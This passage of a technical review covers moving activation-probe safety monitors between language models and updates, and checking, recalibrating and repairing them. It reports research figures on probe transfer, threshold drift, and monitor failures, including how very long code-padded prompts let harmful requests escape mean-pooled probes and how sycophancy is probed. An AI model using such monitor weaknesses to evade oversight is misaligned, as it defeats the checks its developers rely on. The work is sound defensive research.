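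The last two columns of the table show anchored probes applied to a model they weren't trained on. "Average source" is the mean over all the other models. "Chosen source" uses the probe that worked best on the remaining source models, so the choice needs no labels from the target model.

| Task | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Moved, average source | Moved, chosen source |
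|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two options | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| MMLU, two options | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| SciQ, two options | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| Safety, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Safety, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| Correctness, MATH-500 | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

Within one model, rewriting activations as angles reduces probe performance only slightly, and improves it in mathematics. With a chosen source, the moved probes kept most of the amount by which the anchored probes' AUROC exceeded 0.5: 91% on trivia (including four-option versions), 85% on safety and 88% on mathematics.

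Moving a probe to another model reduces performance more when the monitor can allow only a limited number of false alarms. At a 10% false-positive rate, the anchored probes caught 82% of unsafe BeaverTails responses in their own model and 64% in the new one. For Toxic-chat, recall fell from 66% to 53%. Performance also depends on which model the probe comes from. The BeaverTails probe from Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.829 on Mistral-7B, but the probe from Mistral-7B scored 0.429 on Llama-3.1-8B.

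Results were worse when the data changed along with the model. After transfer to another model, a probe trained on BeaverTails scored 0.651 on Toxic-chat, while one trained on Toxic-chat scored 0.796 on BeaverTails. Toxic-chat prompts lie further from BeaverTails anchors than BeaverTails prompts do from Toxic-chat anchors, which may explain part of the difference, but mixing anchors from both datasets did not consistently help.

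### When the new model often answers wrongly

The low TruthfulQA figures come mainly from one target, Llama-3.2-3B. A probe trained on that model works well on it, but probes from the other five models averaged 0.464. Llama-3.2-3B was also the least accurate of the six models on these questions, answering 55.8% correctly. Across all the trivia tests, probes transferred better to more accurate target models (a rank correlation of 0.976).

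The moved probes may mostly detect which option the model is about to choose. That choice is a good guide to the correct option when the model is usually right, but close to useless when it is right 56% of the time. Probes trained to predict the model's choice did transfer almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.983 from a chosen source. One could test this explanation by scoring the moved probes only on questions that the target model gets wrong. If they track the model's choice, their AUROC on those questions should fall far below 0.5.

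The same pattern appeared within the Llama family. A probe trained on a 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.948 on a 70-billion-parameter model, close to the 0.960 of the large model's own probe. A probe moved from the large model to the small one scored only 0.505, compared with 0.682 for the small model's own probe. A developer could therefore train a trivia monitor on a small model, with less compute, and use it on a larger one, but could not rely on the reverse.

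### The failure on GPT-OSS-20B

The mathematics probes trained on other models failed on the mixture-of-experts model GPT-OSS-20B, scoring 0.524, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself scored 0.787. With half as much training data, the scores were 0.531 and 0.785. A linear probe can therefore detect correctness from the anchored coordinates of GPT-OSS, but the rule learned from the other models doesn't work there.

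GPT-OSS is the only mixture-of-experts model in the mathematics test, so it is tempting to blame its router. The evidence doesn't support this. The trivia probes averaged 0.944 on GPT-OSS, higher than the 0.896 for the dense models they were developed on, so routing does not prevent transfer in general. Safety probes transferred poorly to GPT-OSS, with 0.669 on Toxic-chat, but they also dropped to 0.726 on Gemma-3-12B, which is dense. (The BeaverTails results are too noisy to help, because only about three of the 200 GPT-OSS responses in each test set were unsafe.)

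GPT-OSS also differs from the other models in its training and how it approaches a problem. Bakker and Louizos ran it at medium reasoning effort, so its first 128 tokens probably contain preliminary reasoning where the other models have already begun a worked solution. A probe that learned to recognise a promising start in a worked solution might not recognise one in preliminary reasoning. Comparing a dense reasoning model with a mixture-of-experts model that answers directly would help separate the two explanations.

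### One layer or all of them

Joining all the layers did not consistently make probes transfer more accurately. Bakker and Louizos used labelled data from the source models to choose the depth of a local probe. This probe matched the global probe on BeaverTails (both 0.864), scored lower on Toxic-chat (0.820 against 0.836) and scored slightly higher on mathematics (0.785 against 0.780). The main advantage of the global probe is that it doesn't require choosing a depth.

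Joining layers made a larger difference when the new model was a fine-tuned version of the original. Bakker and Louizos trained XSTest probes on two Qwen2.5 models, then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples to refuse unsafe requests. They used the six layers from Duan's benchmark and averaged the single-layer results over them. The figures below are changes in AUROC after LoRA training on 256 examples.

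| Model | Ordinary, one layer | Anchored, one layer | Anchored, six layers joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.097 | −0.068 | −0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.081 | −0.130 | −0.003 |

In the 7B model, the single-layer anchored probes lost more than the ordinary ones, so anchors alone do not protect a monitor. Most of the benefit may come from combining layers. An ordinary probe trained on the same six layers joined together would show how much the anchors add.

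### Rotating one model onto another

Instead of changing coordinates in both models, a developer can look for a map from one model's space to the other's. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, do this with orthogonal Procrustes, a method for finding the rotation that best superimposes two sets of points. They ran 600 unlabelled sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, through both models and took the activation at the end of each. After subtracting each model's average, they looked for the matrix R that minimises

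Σᵢ ‖R aᵢ − bᵢ‖²

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' activations for sentence i. R may rotate or reflect the space but may not stretch it. (If the widths differ, it also places the smaller space inside the larger one, or the reverse.) The solution comes from a singular value decomposition: if Σᵢ bᵢaᵢᵀ = USVᵀ, then R = UVᵀ.

The rotation R converts a probe's weights w in the old model to weights Rw in the new one. The developer calculates the new weights once, and the monitor then takes the same compute to run as any other linear probe. One rotation works for every probe at that layer. The main limitation is that 600 centred sentences span at most 599 of the space's 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions, so R discards any part of the probe outside that span.

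Alpman and Altun tested six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, which give 30 ordered pairs. In their main tests, they matched layers at 0.6 of the depth, which pairs about layer 19 of a 32-layer model with layer 29 of a 48-layer model. The table gives medians over the first 12 pairs for the simplest kind of probe, whose weights are the average activation of one class minus that of the other. Retention is the moved probe's AUROC minus 0.5, divided by the same quantity for a probe of the same kind trained on the target. The table gives the median retention over pairs, which differs slightly from the ratio calculated from the medians in the other columns.

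| Task | Trained on target | Moved | Retention | Moved logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts (hh-rlhf) | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 0.978 |
| Unsafe prompts (XSTest) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% | 0.911 |
| True statements (TruthfulQA) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% | 0.802 |
| Hard problems (MATH-500) | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% | 0.705 |

The other 18 pairs, which all involve Llama or OLMo, had retentions of 87% to 99%. The MATH-500 task here is to tell hard problems from easy ones, so it can't be compared with predicting whether a solution is correct.

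Moving a probe can save little labelling even when retention is high. A new probe trained on the target model matched the moved one after at most 4 labelled prompts on XSTest, about 20 on hh-rlhf and TruthfulQA, and 57 on MATH-500. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining whenever the original texts are available. They see transfer as useful mainly when those texts have been deleted or cannot be shared.

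### Why the simpler probe moved better

Logistic regression usually gives a better probe than the difference between class averages within one model, but it transferred worse on three of the four tasks. This is because the two methods give different weights to directions in which activations vary little. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates with standard deviations of 2 and 0.2, and the classes differ by 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second, so both coordinates separate the classes equally well. A probe that corrects for variance gives the second coordinate ten times the weight of the first and separates the classes by 0.71 standard deviations of its score. The difference between averages gives the second coordinate a tenth of the weight of the first and separates the classes by only 0.50.

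If the map to another model preserves the first coordinate but turns the second into noise of the same size, the variance-corrected probe drops to 0.35, while the simple one stays at 0.50. Real maps seem to do something similar. Alpman and Altun found that the directions with the most variation within a class corresponded better between models, for all 30 pairs and all four tasks.

They could also move gradually from one kind of probe to the other. They replaced the covariance matrix Σ of the activations within each class by

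Σ(γ) = (1 − γ)Σ + γ(tr Σ / d)I

and set w = Σ(γ)⁻¹(m₁ − m₀), where d is the number of coordinates, I is the identity matrix, and m₁ and m₀ are the class averages. At γ = 1 the correction disappears and w is just the difference between averages. Transfer was best there on all four tasks. On TruthfulQA, going from γ = 0.9 to 1 lowered the AUROC within one model from 0.931 to 0.873 but raised it after transfer from 0.813 to 0.824. A developer who tunes a probe for accuracy on the old model can therefore make it less portable.

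More training data can also improve a probe within a model but make it transfer worse. With γ fixed at 0.1, increasing the TruthfulQA training set from 30 to 300 statements raised accuracy within a model from 0.826 to 0.889 but lowered accuracy after transfer from 0.719 to 0.625. The larger set probably helped the probe use details specific to the source model. Alpman and Altun predicted that the simple probe's advantage would shrink as the training set grew, but it didn't shrink on any of the tasks.

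The logistic probe sometimes transfers better than the simple one. In detecting prompt injections (instructions hidden in text to hijack a model) in a dataset unlike the training data, it scored 0.835 against the simple probe's 0.781. Replacing three quarters of the anchor sentences with equal parts code, dialogue and text in other languages raised these scores to 0.944 and 0.887.

### Why a closer fit gave worse transfer

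Alpman and Altun compared the rotation with five less restrictive maps, including ridge regression (a linear map that may also stretch and shrink) and small neural networks. The rotation moved probes best, although the other maps predicted the target's activations more closely. With 600 anchors, the moved probes had an average AUROC of 0.878 across the four tasks under the rotation and 0.81 to 0.85 under the alternatives. The mapped activations had an average cosine of 0.60 with the real ones under the rotation and 0.66 to 0.71 under the alternatives. With 20,000 anchors, the rotation still had a higher AUROC than ridge regression, 0.891 against 0.870.

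Ridge regression can cause this because it multiplies each direction by σ²/(σ² + λ), where σ² measures how much the anchors vary along the direction and λ is a penalty that prevents overfitting. With λ = 10, a direction with σ² = 100 keeps 91% of its length and one with σ² = 1 keeps 9%. This shrinkage hardly affects the fit, because 97% of the variation in the SQuAD sentences lies in the strongest quarter of directions. But 20% of the TruthfulQA probe's squared weight and 40% of the MATH-500 probe's lie in the other three quarters. Ridge regression compressed the weakest quarter seven times as much as the strongest, which bent the probes away from the directions that separate the classes in the target. A rotation avoids this compression because it preserves the length of every direction it maps.

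A developer should therefore not choose a map by how well it reconstructs neutral text. The text used to fit the map matters more than the map's flexibility. Fitting the rotation on unlabelled prompts of the same kind as the task raised its average to 0.902, with most of the gain on TruthfulQA.

### Labels about the prompt and labels about the model

The labels in all four tasks describe the input. For example, a harmful prompt is harmful whichever model receives it. Alpman and Altun also tested a label that describes the model's behavior, which was whether it changes its answer to agree with an opinion the user has stated, a form of sycophancy. They used four models and tested transfer across 12 pairs. Logistic probes scored 0.82 on the model they were trained on and 0.62 after transfer, while the simpler probes fell from 0.78 to 0.71.

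A moved probe may fail because the map loses the direction, or because the two models behave differently on the same prompt. In the second case, even a perfect copy of the old probe would predict the old model's behaviour. To separate these causes, the researchers scored the old probe on the old model's activations against the new model's labels. On prompts where the user's opinion ran against both models' own answers, the simple probe's average AUROC was 0.913 with the old labels, 0.800 with the new labels and 0.798 after the move. Nearly all of the loss came from disagreement between the models, which had the same label on only 70% of these prompts.

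That result doesn't hold for every probe or set of prompts. For logistic probes, the lost direction caused about half the damage. Over all 300 test prompts, it accounted for 69% of the simple probe's smaller loss, though with wide uncertainty. The prompts also cover only 32 claims.

Bakker and Louizos's results show that labels about a model's behaviour can sometimes transfer. Their safety labels describe a response the probe has read, and their trivia probes can detect a choice the model is about to make. Sycophancy is harder to read from a single activation because it depends on a comparison with how the model would have answered if the user had said nothing. Predicting mathematical correctness is closer to sycophancy, because the outcome is still hundreds of tokens away. It transferred among four models but failed on GPT-OSS.

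### Anchored angles or a rotation?

Alpman and Altun compared the two methods on their own tasks, and the rotation clearly did better. With 600 SQuAD sentences as anchors and logistic probes for both, the rotation averaged 0.820 and the global anchored method 0.712. The gap was wider with the simple probe, which caught 81% of unsafe prompts after a rotation and 41% with anchored angles, at a 5% false-alarm rate on XSTest. Rescaling every layer to the same length improved the anchored method only to 0.735. The rotation also uses only one layer and stores 7 kilobytes per probe, while the anchored method uses every layer and stores 148 megabytes of anchor activations.

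These results may understate how well anchored angles work, because Bakker and Louizos used them differently. They took their anchors from each task's own training prompts, whereas the anchors here were SQuAD sentences, which have nothing to do with harmful requests or mathematics. If every anchor is far from every input, the angles may capture little of the differences that matter. Anchored probes still scored 0.75 to 0.98 on the model they were trained on, so neutral anchors did not destroy the signal, but they may have made the probes transfer less well to other models. Bakker and Louizos also tested responses and partial solutions, whereas the rotation's results come from the end of a prompt.

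The choice of method may depend on whether the developer still has text from the old task. Without any, neutral anchors are the only option, and the rotation is better supported. If the prompts are still available, both methods could use them, and the comparison on neutral text does not show which would work better.

### Stitching related models together

An earlier approach, model stitching, learns an unrestricted linear map plus an offset. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained such maps in both directions between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, with a penalty when mapping an activation to the other model and back did not recover the original. They then mapped activations from Pythia-160M to Pythia-70M and applied a probe trained on the smaller model. Averaged over eight classification datasets,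 this probe was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model.

Probes built on a few SAE features were less reliable. They usually beat chance without retraining but did poorly on datasets about code and language identification. Retraining the probe on the same transferred features largely fixed this, so the features were still usable but the old decision rule no longer fit them. In GPT-2, features that respond to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while those that respond to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly, with few in between.

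Whole dictionaries lost more when transferred. A dictionary from Gemma-2-2B left 21% of the variation unexplained in its own model and 42% after Chen and colleagues moved it to Gemma-2-9B. Still, starting from a transferred dictionary instead of random weights reduced the computation needed to train a Pythia-160M dictionary to high accuracy by 30% to 50%.

### Does equal depth mean equal function?

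Chen and his co-authors fixed a layer in the smaller model and picked the layer in the larger one whose activations were most closely related to it by a linear correlation measure. They did not match layers by relative depth.

| Models | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3 of 6 layers (50%) | 4 of 12 layers (33%) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 6 of 12 layers (50%) | 10 of 24 layers (42%) |
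| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 20 of 26 layers (77%) | 33 of 42 layers (79%) |

Only the Gemma pair agrees closely with relative depth. But probes also transferred well when Alpman and Altun matched every model at a relative depth of 0.6, so a close depth match may not be necessary. A probe can often read the same property at many layers of one model, and a map fitted to any of those layers might work.

Successful transfer also does not show that the two layers represent the property in the same way. On MATH-500, the moved probe kept about 95% of the AUROC margin above 0.5, even though its cosine similarity with the target's own probe was only about 0.13.

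Depth matters for some properties. When Alpman and Altun matched layers at 0.5 of the depth instead of 0.6, retention on TruthfulQA fell from 86% to 59%, while on MATH-500 it rose slightly to 98%. The representation of truthfulness may still be forming halfway through these models, and may form at a slightly different depth in each.

The source and target layers were at the same relative depth, so these results can't show whether matching depths is best. A direct test would keep the source probe at 0.6, fit a separate rotation to every layer of the target, and record the AUROC at each. A peak near 0.6 in most model pairs would support matching by relative depth. If scores were similar over a wide range of layers, 0.6 would be a convenient choice, but its score wouldn't be evidence that the layers correspond.

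## Checking, recalibrating and repairing a reused monitor

A developer who moves a monitor to a new layer, checkpoint or model has to check it before relying on its alarms. The order of the checks matters because a mistake in an early check can make the later measurements meaningless.

| Step | What it needs | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm tokenisation, layer and token position | Stored prompts and their old scores | The probe is running on the wrong vector |
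| 2. Measure AUROC | A small labelled set | The direction has turned, or the signal has gone |
| 3. Reset the threshold | Benign prompts of the kind expected in use | Scores have shifted or stretched |
| 4. Measure recall at the operating false-positive rate | Labelled harmful prompts | Too few harmful prompts reach the threshold |
| 5. Compare with a text-only classifier | Labelled prompts from another source | The probe mostly detects alarming words |

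The developer can then accept the monitor, repair it or train a new one.

### Is the probe reading the right vector?

The developer first tokenises some stored prompts with the old and new software and compares the results, which requires no labels. In Tsatsos's experiments the tokens matched exactly, because the models in each family share a tokeniser and he gave them plain text. Chat models, however, receive each prompt inside a template, which can change between releases. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested probes for harmful prompts across 16 public updates of open models. The update from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct added a default system message to every prompt.

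Token position can change whether false positives rise or fall after a model update. After the Llama update, the false-positive rate more than doubled when the probe averaged activations over the user's words, but fell by at least half when the probe used the last position of the template. Shire and Kim also reselected the layer for the second test, so position may not be the only cause of the difference.

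Small numerical differences in activations are not a reason to reject a monitor. When Shire and Kim ran the same Mistral model on two types of GPU, the activations matched exactly at only one of 17 layers, but the false-positive rate changed by no more than 0.3% of its value. A practical test is to run the old model in the new software and check that the monitor's scores are almost the same as before. If they are not, the software is probably reading the wrong layer or position, and repairing the probe won't help.

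### How a stable AUROC can hide a failure

A small labelled set can reveal a large drop in AUROC but not a small one. With 50 harmful and 50 benign prompts, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.03, so a drop to 0.70 would be obvious but a drop to 0.85 could be noise. Using 200 of each halves the standard error. Scoring the same prompts on the old and new models also makes the comparison more precise.

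Even a precise AUROC doesn't show whether a threshold still gives the intended false-positive rate. For 18 combinations of model update and dataset, Shire and Kim set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts on the old model, then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the new one. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten combinations and fell by at least half in one. No AUROC changed by more than 0.006, and none of the 18 met Duan's criteria for a stale monitor, which use only AUROC.

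Eight of the ten increases came from one set of nine combinations, nearly all of which were updates from a base model to its chat version. The other set mostly compared successive chat models or stages of chat training, and only three of its nine rates changed that much. The two sets also differed in prompt format, so we can't attribute the difference to the kind of update.

The consequences depend on how rare harmful prompts are. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and its monitor has 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The monitor catches 800 harmful prompts and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 7% of its alarms are correct. Duan found that recall fell by a median of 10 percentage points for harmfulness probes at this false-positive rate. With a drop of that size, the monitor in this example would miss another 100 harmful prompts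 a day.

In Shire and Kim's worst case, the update from Mistral-7B v0.1 to its chat version, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would mean about 151,000 false alarms a day on the same traffic. When the chat model was updated from version 0.1 to 0.2, recall instead fell from 74% to 37%, while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. The service would miss about 370 more harmful prompts a day, and daily false alarms would fall from 10,000 to several hundred. This update also changed how the model encodes token positions and how far back each token can attend, so the new weights may not be the only cause.

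### Setting the threshold on the right prompts

A developer who has kept the benign prompts used to set the old threshold can score them with the new model and count how many now exceed it. Shire and Kim also tested an estimate that uses only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of those scores:

estimated false-positive rate = 1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)

where T is the threshold and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Suppose benign scores originally had a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 2, with T = 0.65. The estimate is then 1%. If the update changes the mean to −3 and the standard deviation to 2.4, it rises to 6.4%.

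Shire and Kim compared both methods with an AUROC check across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. They counted a monitor as damaged if its false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved.

| Check | Damaged monitors flagged | Undamaged monitors passed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, using Duan's limits | 2% | 100% |
| Estimated rate | 92% | 90% |
| Direct count on stored prompts | 94% | 89% |

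The direct count is simpler and works about as well. If the false-positive rate has changed, the developer can set a new threshold from the same scores. In the first set of nine combinations, this brought the average rate to within 2% of its target.

The benign prompts used to set the threshold have to resemble the traffic the monitor will receive. Alpman and Altun set a threshold for 5% false alarms on benign prompts from a prompt-injection dataset, then applied it to XSTest's safe but alarmingly worded prompts. The moved probe flagged 31% of them, and a probe trained on the new model flagged 27%, so most of the excess over 5% came from the choice of prompts rather than from moving the probe. When they set the threshold on other safe XSTest prompts, the rate returned to about 5%.

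The benign prompts also need to be numerous. With 1,000 of them and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores. Even when the threshold is fixed, testing it on 1,000 new prompts measures a 1% false-positive rate only to within about 0.6 percentage points. With 10,000 prompts, the margin is about 0.2 points.

Harmful prompts in the benign set can make the threshold too high. Ten with very high scores would take the top ten places and push the threshold above every benign prompt's score. When Shire and Kim added the ten highest-scoring harmful prompts to a set of 1,000, recall fell to between 0.6% and 1.7%. Ten randomly mislabelled prompts would usually lower recall less, because they wouldn't all score so high.

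One way to avoid storing benign prompts is to set the new threshold so that the monitor flags the same share of live traffic as before. This fails if the traffic also changes. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5%, recall fell to between 21% and 32%, because the method raised the threshold to keep the flagged share constant.

Another shortcut is to recalculate the means and standard deviations used to standardise the probe's input. Shire and Kim trained their probes on equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, so the original mean lay between the two groups. Live traffic is almost all benign, so subtracting its mean moves ordinary prompts towards the harmful side. Recalculating from live traffic raised the false-positive rate to between 5 and 24 times its target, compared with between 1.0 and 1.7 times when using the balanced training prompts.

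The target rate depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose a threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on legitimate cybersecurity questions. Under these weights, a rise of one percentage point in false alarms on ordinary traffic counts as much as a rise of ten points in missed attacks.

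A second classifier can reduce the harm from false alarms. Kramár and colleagues accepted the probe's decision when its score was very high or very low and sent the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. A developer who uses this arrangement has to check both thresholds after an update.

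### Recall at the new threshold

Recall is easy to misread before the threshold is reset. In the Mistral update that caused so many false alarms, recall rose from 40% to 79%. After Shire and Kim reset the threshold, it was 35%, slightly below its original level. The apparent improvement came entirely from the monitor flagging more prompts of every kind.

A correct false-positive rate also doesn't show that a monitor works, because setting the threshold on suitable benign prompts gives roughly the intended rate for any score, even a random one. Alpman and Altun set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on XSTest. Their moved probes caught 81% of unsafe prompts when built from the difference between class averages and 51% when built with logistic regression. The new model's own probes, built from class averages, caught 86%.

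The number of labelled harmful prompts limits how precisely a developer can measure recall. With 100 prompts and a true recall of 80%, the measured recall will usually be between 72% and 88%. That is too few prompts to reliably detect the ten-point drop Duan found, so the developer needs several hundred.

### Would a text-only classifier do as well?

A moved probe can pass all the checks above by detecting alarming words. Comparing it with a text-only classifier helps test for this. Tsatsos found that a probe's advantage over such a classifier can be large on one set of prompts and small on another, so the comparison should include prompts from a source not used to develop either one.

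Alpman and Altun give an example of how test results on familiar prompts can mislead. Two text classifiers, one based on word frequencies and one on a small language model, reached an AUROC of 0.996 on prompt injections like those in their training data. But they raised false alarms on 22% and 43% of 100 harmless prompts that contained typical trigger words, while the moved probe raised none. These harmless prompts are synthetic, so the rates on real traffic could be quite different.

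If the text classifier does as well as the probe at the same false-positive rate, the developer may prefer it. Its scores depend only on the prompt, so replacing the monitored model doesn't change them.

### Changed model or changed inputs?

A monitor can also become less accurate because people start using the model differently. With no change to the model, the average AUROC of Bakker and Louizos's ordinary probes for mathematical correctness fell from 0.779 on MATH-500 to 0.630 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

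Long inputs can cause a much larger loss. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on short prompts, then inserted attack requests into very long prompts made mostly of code. Their long benign prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
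| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Same, but using the highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The linear probe fails because averaging scores over all tokens dilutes the harmful request. Suppose harmful tokens score +3, all others score −1, and the threshold is 0. A 200-token prompt with 100 harmful tokens averages +1, so the monitor flags it. If someone adds 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average falls to −0.9996 and the monitor misses the request.

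Taking the maximum creates the opposite problem, because a long prompt has more chances to contain a misleading token. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, a prompt of 1,000 tokens causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time. Averaging over ten neighbouring tokens before taking the maximum reduces both problems. Training on long prompts also works, but it was 22 times as expensive.

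A developer who has kept the old model can run old and recent labelled prompts through both models to find out whether accuracy fell because the inputs changed or because the model did. If the monitor does poorly on recent prompts in both models but still works on old prompts in the new one, the inputs have changed. If it works on old prompts in the old model but fails on them in the new one, the change in the model is the cause. The template has to stay the same throughout, or a change of format will look like a change in the model. Accuracy also falls when users try to evade detection, whether or not the model has changed.

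### Predicting which monitors will go stale

A developer with dozens of monitors may want to know which to check first. Duan trained standard machine-learning models to predict how much each probe's AUROC would change after an update, using only information available beforehand:

- the model, task, layer and type of update
- the probe's accuracy, calibration and recall on the original model
- how far these exceeded the minimum requirements
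- the geometry of the original activations, such as the distance between the class averages and the spread around them

The simplest alternative to a learned predictor is a lookup table, which might predict the average change for the same update, layer and task. Duan compared the best learned predictor with the best of eight such tables, using the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes. Each test left one group out of the training data.

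| Group left out | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | +0.092 |
| One monitoring task | 0.617 | 0.669 | +0.053 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | +0.026 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | +0.136 |

Duan had required a gain of at least 0.05 in two of the four tests, and three reached it. The weakest result came from the test on an unseen model, which is the case a developer faces when replacing one model with another. With only two models, the predictor had to learn from one and apply what it learned to the other.

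The largest gain may also be overstated. Duan counted LoRA and merged LoRA as separate families, although they affect probes almost identically, so holding out either one still left near-duplicates in the training data. Choosing the best of several predictors for each test could also inflate the smaller gains.

Even so, the ranking could save effort. Duan checked the 30% of probes with the highest predicted risk and found up to 38 percentage points more of the large AUROC drops than with the alternatives. The ranking can't replace the threshold check, because it predicts changes in AUROC, and in Shire and Kim's data the size of the AUROC drop had no clear relation to the change in the false-positive rate.

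### Realigning the new activations

If AUROC has fallen and there are no labels for a new probe, the developer can try to undo the change in the activations. Duan's method has three steps:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and save each pair of activations from the monitor's layer.
2. Fit a matrix A that maps each new activation x as closely as possible to the old activation for the same prompt.
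3. Apply the old probe to A·x instead of x.

In the invented monitor whose first two coordinates had been swapped, A would swap them back. The unsafe prompt would again have the activation (2.0, 0.4, 0.5) and score 1.6. As with a rotation between two models, the developer can use Aᵀw as the probe's weights instead of applying A to each activation.

Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, task, update, layer and training sample. In 105, the probe had not deteriorated enough to need repair. Realignment repaired all the other 111, including 51 privacy probes and 27 harmfulness probes. The privacy probes returned to an AUROC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

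Two controls tested whether any map would have worked as well. One replaced A with a random rotation, and the other fitted A after shuffling the pairs, so that each new activation was matched to the old activation for a different prompt. The probes performed much worse with either map than with no map. The repair therefore depends on information about how the update changed the activations.

The perfect success rate is partly due to a lenient definition. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it recovered at least half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, so a probe that fell from 0.85 to 0.65 would count as repaired at 0.71. The results for privacy show that typical repairs were much better than that. But Duan used only two models, and the largest updates were small adapters, so the result doesn't show that realignment would work after full retraining.

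It also leaves the threshold untested. Shire and Kim realigned activations using either ridge regression or a rotation and kept the original threshold. The false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 of their tests with ridge regression and in 13 of 27 with a rotation. Their probes had kept their AUROC before realignment, so these tests provide little evidence about how well the method repairs ranking. A developer who realigns a monitor still has to reset its threshold and measure recall again.

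### Repair or retrain

If ranking and recall are good once the threshold has been reset, the developer can accept the monitor. If ranking has deteriorated, the choice between realigning the monitor and training a new probe depends mainly on whether labels are available. Training a new probe is usually easier if the developer has labels that describe the prompts. Realignment needs paired activations from the old model, so the developer has to save them before deleting that model.

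A new probe may also work better than the old one did on its original model, as it did in all of Tsatsos's successor models. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that truthfulness probes trained on OLMo-3's later chat and reasoning versions made fewer errors than those trained on its base version, at every number of labels.

A developer who has no labels but has the same monitor on several older models can rotate each probe onto the new model and average the rotated probes. On three of Alpman and Altun's four tasks, this closed 38% to 46% of the gap between a single moved probe and the new model's own probe, though AUROC rose by only 0.006 to 0.018. Combining a moved probe with a few new labels was less reliable, and met their standard for a useful improvement on only one of the four tasks.

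If a new probe also does poorly, the developer should try other layers with the same labels before concluding that the model no longer represents the property. If the monitor tracks the model's own behaviour, the developer first has to collect and label the new model's responses.
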